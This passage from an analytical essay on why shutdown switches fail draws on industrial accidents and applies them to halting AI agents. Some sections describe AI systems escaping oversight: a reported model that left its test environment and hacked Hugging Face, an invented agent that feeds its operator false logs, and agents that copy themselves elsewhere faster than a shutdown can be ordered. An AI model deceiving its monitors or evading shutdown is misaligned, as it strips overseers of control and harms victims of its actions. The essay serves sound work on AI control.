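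Keeping every old flag and function would not be safe either. Knight's loss came from code that it had kept for nine years without using, and deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented it. An engineer can tell which items to keep only if somebody has recorded what they are for. A note beside a flag saying that it is the only quick way to stop a feature would do the job that a warning beside the padlock could have done at Buncefield. (This comparison and the AI examples that follow are inferences, not documented incidents.)

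Instructions also go out of date when people leave. Suppose a company's instructions name two engineers, either of whom can halt its AI agents, and each has a 20% chance of leaving or changing jobs in any year. If they move independently, the chance that both have gone is 13% after two years and 45% after five. A reorganisation could also move both on the same day. The company could name a role instead, such as the engineer on call, but would then have to give whoever fills that role the access needed to halt the agents.

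A company's register of running agents may be incomplete too. If the company uses the register to halt its agents, any agent missing from it keeps running. A drill would not reveal the omission if it used the same register to count the agents that stopped. With 90 agents registered, the drill would show that 90 out of 90 had stopped, even if unregistered agents were still running.

Comparing the register with a second list can give an estimate of how many agents the register is missing. Suppose the register lists 90 agents, and a model supplier's bills show 60, of which 54 are on the register. The register therefore includes 90% of the agents on the bills. If it includes the same share of all the company's agents, the company has about 100, and about ten are missing from the register. Six of those appear on the bills, which leaves about four on neither list. The true number is probably higher,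 because an agent that someone set up informally, perhaps on a personal account, is likely to be missing from both.

### When models write the code

AI models now write much of the code that engineers at AI companies have to understand. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing code line by line.

The effect on knowledge of shutdown controls has to be inferred. An engineer who writes a stop command has to work out which credentials it needs and what else depends on it, and will probably remember some of this a year later. After approving one written by a model, the same engineer may remember only that it passed its tests. If models produce code faster than people can study it, even a careful reviewer will know only a small part of it well. Changes like the one that disconnected Power Peg's counter could become more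 frequent, and fewer people would recognise the names in a warning message.

But models can also do much of the work that people neglected in these cases. People tend to put this work off because it is dull. Before an engineer moves a function, a model can search the code for everything that relies on it. It can correct the emergency instructions whenever someone renames a flag, and check each week whether the people named in them still work at the company. A company that used models this way could have more accurate documentation than most human teams keep. The volume of code would also matter less if an engineer could ask a model how the stop path works and get a correct answer within a minute.

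This argument is strongest for facts that a model can find in the code, which may not include the reasons for a decision. A model can see that a flag turns off a summary feature, but it may have no way to know that the team meant to keep the flag for emergencies unless someone wrote that down. A perfectly maintained copy of TAV's instructions would still have described the padlock as a security feature. A model may also misread the code and put its mistake into the instructions, and another copy of the same model may miss it when checking them.

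The model may also be unavailable when people need its help. If the assistant that explains the stop path runs on the same model that the company has to halt, its explanation will become unavailable when the model stops. A company can easily avoid this by keeping a plain copy of the instructions elsewhere, as long as it keeps that copy up to date.

People need practice as well as accurate documents. The shift supervisor at Fukushima had the right figure for the water in the condenser's tank, and his crew still closed the valve. An engineer who has read good instructions but has never halted an agent may not know how long a halt normally takes, or what the screen shows when the halt has worked. If the agent still appears to be running after thirty seconds, the engineer will have to guess whether to wait or try something else.

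## Changes that put the system beyond the switch's reach

An engineer who knows exactly how to halt a system may still stop only part of it if the system has grown or moved since the switch was designed. Tests of the switch will miss this if they check only the parts it was built to stop.

Two accidents at American chemical plants show how this happens. In both, the safeguard was a pressure relief system, which, like a trip, acts automatically, opening a valve when the pressure passes a limit. The system protects only the equipment connected to it, and only if it releases material to a safe place.

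### The reboiler at Geismar

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger exploded at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers. CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the accident to valves the company had installed 12 years earlier.

One of the plant's distillation columns separated propylene from propane, using two heat exchangers called reboilers. Hot water flowing through each reboiler's tubes boiled the liquid propane in the shell around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and open pipes connected them to the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected all three vessels.

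The water left an oily deposit in the tubes, and the plant had to stop the column to clean them. Williams found that one reboiler could supply enough heat, and in 2000 its managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the two reboilers. From 2001, crews could close off a dirty reboiler, clean it while the other ran, and then keep it on standby. But a standby reboiler with its valves closed had no open path to the relief valve.

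Reboiler B went on standby in February 2012, reportedly full of nitrogen. Over the next 16 months liquid propane got in, perhaps through a valve that leaked or was opened by mistake. The shell had no instrument to detect it. On the morning of the accident, the water flow through the working reboiler had dropped, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. At 8:33 he probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B. The propane expanded as it warmed, but closed valves cut it off from the relief valve, and about three minutes later the steel shell split. The supervisor and an operator died, 167 people reported injuries, and the plant stayed shut for 18 months.

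Williams had several chances to find the danger. US rules required a management of change review, a formal check of how a modification would affect existing safeguards, before the modification was made. Williams started this review on 2 March 2001, when the plant was already running with the new valves. Six departments answered on a checklist that nobody needed to lock the valves open, that the existing procedures were adequate and that the change did not need a fuller hazard analysis. The relevant procedure was a general one for starting any reboiler on the site, and its steps were based on the process fluid running through the tubes, the reverse of the arrangement in these two.

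A separate pre-startup safety form had a question about whether the relief valves were lined up and the valves leading to them were sealed open. Nobody answered it, and managers approved the form anyway.

The rules also required a hazard analysis at least every five years. The 2001 team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboiler valves by mistake, and expected only a minor upset. The 2006 team saw the danger and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. But the contractor leading the analysis wrongly believed both reboilers ran at once. Staff sealed open a valve only on the reboiler in service, and in January 2010 the company's tracking system listed the recommendation as complete.

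The 2011 team relied on that entry and recorded both reboilers as protected without inspecting them. It asked only for an update to the drawing. In May 2012 the engineering records coordinator noticed that the list of seals covered only the reboiler in service, and added a note to the drawing saying so. The drawing now matched the plant, but the standby reboiler was still unprotected.

Reviews can fail together, as the two breakers at Salem did. The 2011 review repeated the 2006 review's mistake because it took its facts from the earlier review's records. Inspecting the reboilers in person could have exposed the error.

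The remedy proposed in 2006 also depended heavily on the people carrying it out. The CSB points out that if the team had asked for a relief valve on each reboiler, the job would have been harder for staff to get wrong. IChemE likewise ranks a relief valve mounted on the vessel itself above seals and procedures. ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire* (2016) reports that Williams redesigned the reboilers after the accident so that they cannot be isolated from their relief valves.

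### The blowdown drum at Texas City

One modification removed the protection at Geismar, but at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, a safeguard became inadequate over decades as the unit around it changed.

On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower during a startup. Three relief valves opened as they should and sent flammable liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges. The drum overfilled too, and liquid shot out of a stack open to the air. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

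Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* dates the drum's construction to the 1950s. By 2005, 58 relief valves emptied into it, according to the CSB. BP had not completed a study of whether the drum was large enough, and information on its original design and capacity was missing. The CSB concluded that the drum was too small.

A properly designed flare system would have caught the liquid and burned the vapour. Since 1977 the refinery's own standards had called for connecting such drums to a flare or another closed system when a plant outgrew them or underwent major modifications. The unit's capacity later changed substantially, but when the previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum in 1997, it installed an identical one without adding a flare. BP engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but BP did not build it. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety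 Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, cost had discouraged refinery officials from replacing the drum with a flare system.

The drum had already been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, according to the CSB, and the stack caught fire in two of them. Oil & Gas Journal gives four, but it includes only releases since 1995 that formed vapour clouds at ground level. The risk also depended on who was nearby. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the drum.

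Most reviewers at Geismar did not see the danger, whereas at Texas City the refinery's own standard and the 2002 proposal both identified the right remedy. The federal workplace safety regulator did too when it cited a similar drum at the refinery in 1992, though it later withdrew the citation in a settlement. A better review would only have added another recommendation, and the refinery needed someone with the authority and budget to act on it.

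### Why small changes escape review

Management of change works only if someone recognises that a change has happened. The CSB warned in its 2001 safety bulletin *Management of Change* that companies sometimes apply the method only to physical alterations, such as bypassing an interlock, adding equipment or replacing a part with one of a different kind. Companies usually exempt identical replacements, which makes sense for most parts because formally reviewing every new gasket would take too much time. But Amoco's new drum was identical to the old one even though the unit it served had changed.

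The bulletin describes a 1998 fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where nobody had altered any equipment. A storm cut the power while a large drum was filling with hot, tarry oil. The oil in the supply pipe solidified, so the crew could not cool the drum in the usual way. They had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, although an investigation team had recommended one after a similar incident in 1996. About a day and a half after the power cut, the bottom of the drum felt cool and sensors on its outside read 230 °F instead of the usual 800 °F, so the crew decided it was safe to open. The core was still hot and would have taken weeks to cool. Vapour burst out and ignited, killing six people.

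The sensors may have measured the outer surface accurately, but the crew was now using them to judge something else. The CSB advises defining safe limits for each task, so that workers can tell when a departure from normal is large enough to need a review.

Gradual growth can stay below any such limit. Suppose a company reviews its stop path whenever the number of AI agents grows by more than 10% in a single step, then expands ten times by 8% each. No step triggers a review, but the company now has 2.16 times as many agents as when it last checked the stop path. Measuring growth from the last review rather than the last step would trigger a review at the second expansion. But the company would have to know what the stop path originally covered, which was the kind of information missing for the drum at Texas City.

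To track changes that could put a model beyond the switch's reach, a company can count the sites where the model runs, the outside services it can use and the parties who hold copies of it. Any of these numbers can grow for ordinary business reasons. They are simpler to measure than the gap that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, because neither of those has an agreed scale. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have been more than sufficient to begin with.

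### Data centres that keep running without the grid

Colgan and colleagues studied whether US authorities could quickly halt an AI system that had escaped its operator's control by cutting its electricity, and concluded that they could not do so within the law. Their white paper identifies five failure modes for a shutdown order, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Officials might eventually get a court order, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

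Backup power is the clearest case of a useful improvement that reduces a switch's reach. Data centres have generators so that a storm or a fallen power line does not interrupt service to their customers. The generators also keep the site running if a utility deliberately cuts the power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

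ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, an article by a design company, describes a line failure near Washington after which data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. Officials now rely on this ability. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that during a heatwave in July 2026 the US energy department told East Coast data centres to run on their own generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning.

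Some new data centres barely depend on the grid. Fowlie's *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026) reports that about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already powers US data centres, and that companies have announced or planned another 90. They pay extra for it to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Much of this capacity may never be built. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a narrower count of 12 projects that would rely mainly on their own power, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, and reports that New Mexico's top land official had rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest planned campuses. When the gas turbines at a smaller off-grid site in Virginia went down for 24 hours, the data centre ran on diesel generators. Even a site that makes its own power may therefore have a second supply.

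The site's operator can still switch off the computers. Losing the grid as a switch matters when the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has itself been compromised. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented computers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot step in, because the licence gave it no operational control over the adapted agent.

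A power cut might still work, but slowly. Diesel generators need refuelling, so authorities could stop the deliveries and wait. At a site with its own gas turbines, they could close the gas supply. These options are inferences from how generators work, and each would require a different company's cooperation. Waiting is also of little use against an agent that can move. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

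### Tasks already issued, copies and downloaded weights

Stopping a model prevents it from issuing new instructions, but does not withdraw the ones it has already issued. Suppose an agent schedules 40 supplier payments for the afternoon, and the company halts it at noon. The bank holds valid orders and will pay them. The agent may also have rented a server, set a program to run every hour or passed work to another company's agent, and any of these could continue after the halt. (This and the other examples of issued tasks are inferences, not documented incidents.)

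The amount of unfinished work follows from a standard result in queueing theory, Little's law:

tasks in progress = tasks started per minute × average duration in minutes

If a company's agents hand 20 tasks a minute to outside services, and each task takes 30 minutes, about 600 are in progress at any moment. Suppose the company then starts using its agents for tasks that take three hours each. If the agents hand off tasks at the same rate, halting them now leaves about 3,600 tasks running. The stop command hasn't changed, and a test that only checks whether the agents stop would give the same result as before.

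Some tasks are harmless if they run to completion, and stopping others halfway, such as a database transfer, could do more damage than letting them finish. The company therefore needs a list of the tasks its agents have started, with a way to cancel each one or a reason to let it finish.

A developer can lose the ability to shut down a model once others have copies of its weights, the numbers it learned in training that are needed to run it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, it can stop the model there. If it licenses them to a customer or a cloud provider, it may need that party's help. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and closing the developer's own service won't stop those copies. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn that once powerful weights are available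 to the public or to malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very difficult. They list models that run only on specific hardware as one possible safeguard, but rate the technology as still lacking even a working prototype.

More copies also make it less likely that a shutdown will stop all of them. Suppose the authorities have a 95% chance of stopping the system at each site, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of stopping every copy is 60%, and with fifty it is 8%. These figures matter most if one surviving copy can carry on or spread again. Stopping 95% of the copies may be enough if the rest are small, isolated or harmless.

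### The Hugging Face intrusion

A working switch is useful only if someone knows whose switch to use. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that a model it was testing had escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Lawmakers call for a 'kill switch' after rogue AI causes alarm*, 2026). Axios attributes the incident to several agents acting together.

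The damage was at one company and control over the agents was at another. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, for example by closing the accounts an intruder was using, but it had no means of halting a model at OpenAI. For a victim's warning to reach the right switch, somebody has to connect the intrusion to the company running the agents. (This is an inference from who controlled which systems, not a finding about how either company responded.)

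Tracing an intrusion to the agents behind it can be difficult. An intruder's traffic may come from a rented server or a stolen account, and the server's owner may know no more than the victim does. A company that suspects its own agents needs records linking each outgoing connection to the agent that made it. If the agents can reach the internet by a route the company does not record, the company could find nothing in its logs and wrongly conclude that its agents were not involved. Adding a new tool to an agent can create such a route without affecting the stop command.

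OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor watching for trouble. An automatic halt at the source would be faster than waiting for a victim to notice an attack and identify who was responsible. But the halt depends on the monitor recognising the attack, and an agent that has left its intended environment may act outside the monitor's view.

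### When a known data centre is enough

Many people would reply that somebody can turn off the physical computers an AI system runs on. This is true of a large data centre, which cannot be moved across a border and whose operator can shut down the computers whether they run on grid power or diesel. Vermeer, the RAND researcher who said that a local cut-off means unplugging a cable, is right about this case. Barnett and colleagues argue that concentrating AI computing in a few registered data centres would make it easier to track and control, and they see no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting its use there.

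Axios objects that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug. This objection is serious when the computers belong to different companies or are in different countries, but less serious when they are all in one building with one operator, who can shut down the whole building.

The reply holds if four conditions are met. Somebody must know every site where the system is running. The operator of each site must be willing and able to shut the site down, including its backup power. No usable copy of the weights can exist elsewhere. Anything the system has already started outside those sites must be possible to cancel or safe to leave alone. A company testing an unreleased model on its own computers has a good chance of meeting all four, provided the test environment contains the model. If the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was still running only at OpenAI,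 OpenAI could have halted it there, although that would not have undone the intrusion.

The conditions become harder to meet once a model is in wide use. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. A list of the giant training sites would omit most of the places that could run a model.

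If a dangerous system spread worldwide, the remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer examined three in a paper for RAND: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing in resilience immediately to limit what an AI could attack.

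An ordinary business decision, such as signing up a second cloud provider or licensing a model to a customer, can put a system beyond the switch's reach. Many of these decisions are reversible, so a late review could still lead the company to cancel a contract or remove a tool, just as Williams still had 12 years to fix its new valves after reviewing them a few weeks late. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded, so a review even a few weeks after the release may find a problem that nobody can fix.

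## Working switches that nobody uses

Even if a company still controls every copy of its model and has a working stop command, the person on duty may not use it. Stopping the model has an immediate cost, the alarm may be false, and the person may expect someone else to decide.

### The platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Pipelines joined it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Occidental ran Piper Alpha and Claymore, and Texaco ran Tartan. All three sent oil ashore through pipes that met at a junction.

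Rae, who worked on Piper Alpha, later told a National Academies workshop that the platform usually closed for three to six weeks so that crews could remove and test its relief valves. In the summer of 1988, he said, demand for oil was high and Occidental needed the cash flow, so it kept the platform producing during the work.

At about 9:45 p.m. on 6 July, one of the two condensate pumps stopped. They fed condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the oil line to shore. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that all three platforms would have had to shut down without these pumps. The operators could not restart the pump, so they apparently turned to the spare, not knowing that its relief valve was missing. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) reports the public inquiry's conclusion that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate probably leaked out and exploded at about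 10 p.m.

The explosion broke an oil line on the platform and wrecked the radio room. An emergency valve should have cut Piper Alpha off from the shared pipeline, but it apparently did not close tightly, and oil from Claymore and Tartan flowed backwards into the fire. The burning oil heated the platform's gas pipes. At about 10:20 the gas line to Tartan burst, releasing some three tonnes of gas a second. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. (The Lloyd's Market Association (2025) says Claymore stopped its flow 55 minutes after the first explosion.)

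Both platforms could have stopped earlier. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, explains why their managers waited. They knew Piper Alpha had a problem but not how bad it was, and they assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had cut off communications from Piper Alpha. The managers also had no training for an emergency on another platform.

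Waiting for instructions is reasonable when the people who give them can still communicate. The explosion on 6 July made it necessary to stop, but it also left the people who knew this unable to tell the managers. The managers could therefore easily take the lack of an order as a sign that they should carry on.

Divided ownership alone does not explain the delays. Claymore belonged to the same company as Piper Alpha, yet it stopped production about 20 minutes later than Tartan, where a Texaco manager would have had to halt his own company's production to help a competitor.

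Shutting the lines earlier might not have saved the platform. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that stopping the gas almost certainly would not, because the long gas lines held too much gas to release in time. They also think Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas line burst. If so, the managers had less than 20 minutes to prevent the worst by stopping the oil, and they would have had to act before anyone could tell them how serious the fire was.

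Crews on Piper Alpha had switched the fire pumps to manual start to keep them from sucking in divers working near the inlets. Other platforms did this only while divers were close by, but Piper Alpha left its pumps on manual most of the time, even though a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept the men from reaching the pumps to start them. The water might have done little good, because tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fire was worst.

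### Who is allowed to stop it

A simple answer to the managers' hesitation is to let more people order a stop, but some people will do it for no good reason. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez recounts that the authority ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

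AI agents can also obey shutdown commands from strangers. Perez describes a case in which someone changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. To prevent this, a company has to check who is giving the command, but each check can also delay or exclude someone with a good reason to stop the agent.

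Who should be able to stop an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. For physical equipment controlled by an agent, such as an oven, Perez proposes a manual control that anyone present can use without a password. In his example, the only person in the kitchen when the oven overheats is a child with no account. Stopping the oven by mistake would spoil dinner, but stopping an agent that runs a payment system could leave thousands of people unable to pay. The company running that system therefore has better reason to restrict the command, but it then has to make sure that at least one of the few people authorized to use it is always awake.

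The proposed laws on AI kill switches have not settled who would use the switches, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls these points "dangerously unclear".

### Pilots who carry on landing

People may have clear authority to stop something and still not use it. Pilots are supposed to go around, or climb away and try again, when their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

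These pilots know the rule, have the controls in their hands, and, unlike the managers on Claymore and Tartan, do not have to wait for news from anyone else. But going around takes time and fuel, and they can usually see the runway and expect to correct the problem before they reach it. A safe landing makes it easier to continue the next time, much as uneventful startups made it easier to bypass the interlock at Institute.

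The 97% rate at which pilots continue unstable approaches does not measure how likely they are to fail to act in an emergency. Most unstable approaches presumably end in safe landings, and pilots may be readier to abandon the worst ones. HSE's usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten still looks optimistic for a stop that people regard as optional. It allows for mistakes by someone trying to follow the procedure, whereas these pilots have decided they do not need it.

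Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Similar warnings may help with AI agents that reach a violation through a series of sensible-looking steps, none of which seems bad enough to justify a halt. Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is useful notice if the agent takes a step every ten minutes, but if it takes one every second, a person has less than four seconds to respond, and only an automatic halt would be fast enough.

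### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

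In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Among the other 241, a company or other private body withdrew the system in 76, a government agency ordered it stopped in 58, and a court did so in 41. A built-in technical cut-off, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nobody did. He judged that in 340 a stop was available and went unused. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. In 506 of these it was the legal or institutional authority to use means that already existed, and in 126 it was the technology. The proportions depend heavily on the kind of harm:

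| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Agents and other highly autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, resemble the bottom row. They lacked the technology in 30 incidents and the authority in only five. Authorizing more people to press a switch would therefore do little for the systems that cause most concern about shutdown, because many of them had no suitable switch. But this conclusion rests on 35 incidents, and of the 30 that lacked the technology, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

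The 340 unused stops are the closest match to Piper Alpha's neighbours. With the 241 stops that did happen, there were 581 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system, and someone did in about two out of five. The true rate is probably higher, because the database collects things that went wrong, and an engineer who halts an agent before it does any damage may have nothing to report. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back the training of one model that February and frozen some of its training environments in April. These halts were a different kind of stop because they happened during development, but they show that a stop can stay out of public view for months.

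The database is also skewed towards harms the public can see, such as deepfakes, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later. The "no stop" category includes cases in which nobody had time to act. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall knocked into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as "no stop" because the harm was already over.

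Using language models to classify the incidents adds another uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but since most incidents had no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for this question and only 0.32 for whether a stop had been feasible, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure of 340 depends on the second question, so it is much less certain than the 80%. The models could also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the classification of five.

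The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Under his rules, Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as a lack of authority because the law required nobody to remove them. But he also recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically possible, and a reader who gives that more weight would count many of these cases as missing technology instead. The 80% figure is more reliable as a description of the database, since he usually resolved doubtful cases against his own argument. Resolving them the other way would raise it to about 86%.

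### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One stop in 2026 did take effect quickly. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable's filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios headline that gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

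The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a new filter that blocked the method. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

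The episode shows that a company can take its most capable models away from every customer at short notice, even when it disagrees with the reason. But an imprecise switch makes stopping more disruptive. The order covered foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. OpenAI managed a narrower stop that August, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and development continued.

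The withdrawal says much less about an emergency. Anthropic ran the service and could close it. Nobody had to trace a runaway agent or find copies on other people's computers, and the models were not trying to keep running. The government also made the decision, so the case cannot show whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly on an ambiguous warning of its own. (These limits are inferences from Perez's account.)

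It was also an unusually easy time to stop, because Fable had been available for only three days. Few customers could have rebuilt their work around it or forgotten how they had worked without it, as many might have after three years.

### When nobody can manage without it

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt the daily work of organisations around the world and that they need a plan for it. Having a plan also affects whether anyone will be willing to use the switch.

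If a manager considers only money, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a disaster is greater than:

cost of stopping / cost of the disaster

Suppose an agent that handles a company's orders could do $10 million of damage if it went wrong. In its first year, staff can easily take over its work, so a halt costs $50,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is above 0.5%. Five years later the staff who did the work have left, and a halt costs $2 million. The threshold has risen to 20%. A warning that meant a 5% chance of disaster would have justified a halt in the first year but does not justify one now, although the switch and the danger are the same. (The figures are illustrative.)

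The manager who ignores that warning may be making the right choice for the company, so telling staff to be bolder will not solve the problem. But the choice may be bad for everyone else. If outsiders would bear $9 million of the damage, the company would lose only $1 million and would save money by letting the agent run even if disaster were certain. Tartan's managers were in a similar position, since stopping their oil would mainly have benefited the men on Piper Alpha.

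Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. A chemical plant might have 20 operators who can all run a unit by hand when the company puts an AI system in charge of it. If 15% of them leave each year and their replacements learn only to supervise the AI, about nine of the original operators will remain after five years and about four after ten. If the plant assigns people to four-person shifts at random, 38% of shifts will by then have nobody who has ever run the unit by hand. The original operators who remain will also be ten years out of practice.

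Plants have begun to hand this kind of work to AI. The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days in a field test, and deployments followed at another company, ENEOS Materials. The trips and other safety systems stayed separate, so switching off the AI would not have disabled them. But a trip can only halt the unit, so people have to run the plant if it is to keep producing without the AI.

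One proposal would have chemical plants prove that they can run without their AI. A plant would switch off the AI, in a drill or on a simulator, and show that its staff could keep the process within safety and quality limits for 72 hours. It would name the people who may switch the AI off and the conditions under which they must. It would also record how many staff had taken part in a drill and how long the crew took to steady the unit, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. After a real shutdown, the AI would at first only give advice, while staff ran the unit and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

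Such a test would measure the disruption a halt causes, which managers otherwise have to assume. A manager who has watched the crew run the unit by hand for three days knows roughly how much disruption to expect and has less reason to put off a halt. The drills would also maintain the crew's manual skills.

They would be expensive, however, and a crew that is out of practice may run the plant less safely than the AI does, so it makes sense to start on a simulator. It might be reasonable for some plants to shut down the whole process whenever they lose the AI, since a chemical plant, unlike a hospital, can stop completely. But the plant then has to restart, and the explosion at Institute and the fires at Rotterdam and Pasadena all happened during startups. A crew that could keep the plant running by hand would avoid some restarts.

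Hospitals and water companies cannot close and wait until the AI is safe to use again, so Perez proposes a legal duty for them to maintain a minimum service without it, such as sorting patients by urgency or keeping water flowing. This standard is lower than normal operation and probably more realistic. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may never again employ enough radiologists to read them all without it, but it could keep enough to read the urgent ones.

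A second AI system could also take over the work, and for many companies this would be cheaper than keeping people in practice. A firm could run its customer service on one developer's model and keep another developer's model ready. This works unless one cause, such as a stolen login, forces the firm to stop both. People would then have to do the most urgent work, so the firm would need to know what that work was and who could do it.

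## Designs that make a dead switch show itself

A broken shutdown switch may give no sign of the fault until someone tries to use it. Some designs expose the fault during normal operation by making it stop the system or sound an alarm, as the monitor in a microwave oven does when an interlock fails.

### Power that keeps the system running

A fail-safe design uses a supply of energy to keep a system running, so losing the supply stops it. At Salem, an electric current held up the control rods, so they would also drop if a cable broke or the power supply died, and neither fault could go unnoticed.

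This design protects only against part failures that cut off the energy. It can't free a valve that has seized open, and at Salem Unit 1 the breakers stuck even though the current to their undervoltage devices had stopped. It also doesn't protect against a bypass, because a wire clipped across a switch keeps supplying the power that the switch was meant to cut.

Designers also have to decide in advance which state is safe. US design criteria for nuclear plants, as the NRC summarises them, require a protection system that loses power to fail into a safe state, or into one that the designers can show is acceptable for another reason. At Fukushima, the valves that closed on loss of power shut off cooling that the reactor needed, although closing would have been the right response to a broken pipe.

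### The dead-man's control

A train's driver may be more likely to fail without warning than any of its equipment, so a dead-man's control applies the brakes unless the driver keeps doing something, such as holding down a pedal.

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve near Waterfall at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. According to the archive Research Data Australia, the official inquiry determined that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the deadman pedal set. The train had kept accelerating at full power.

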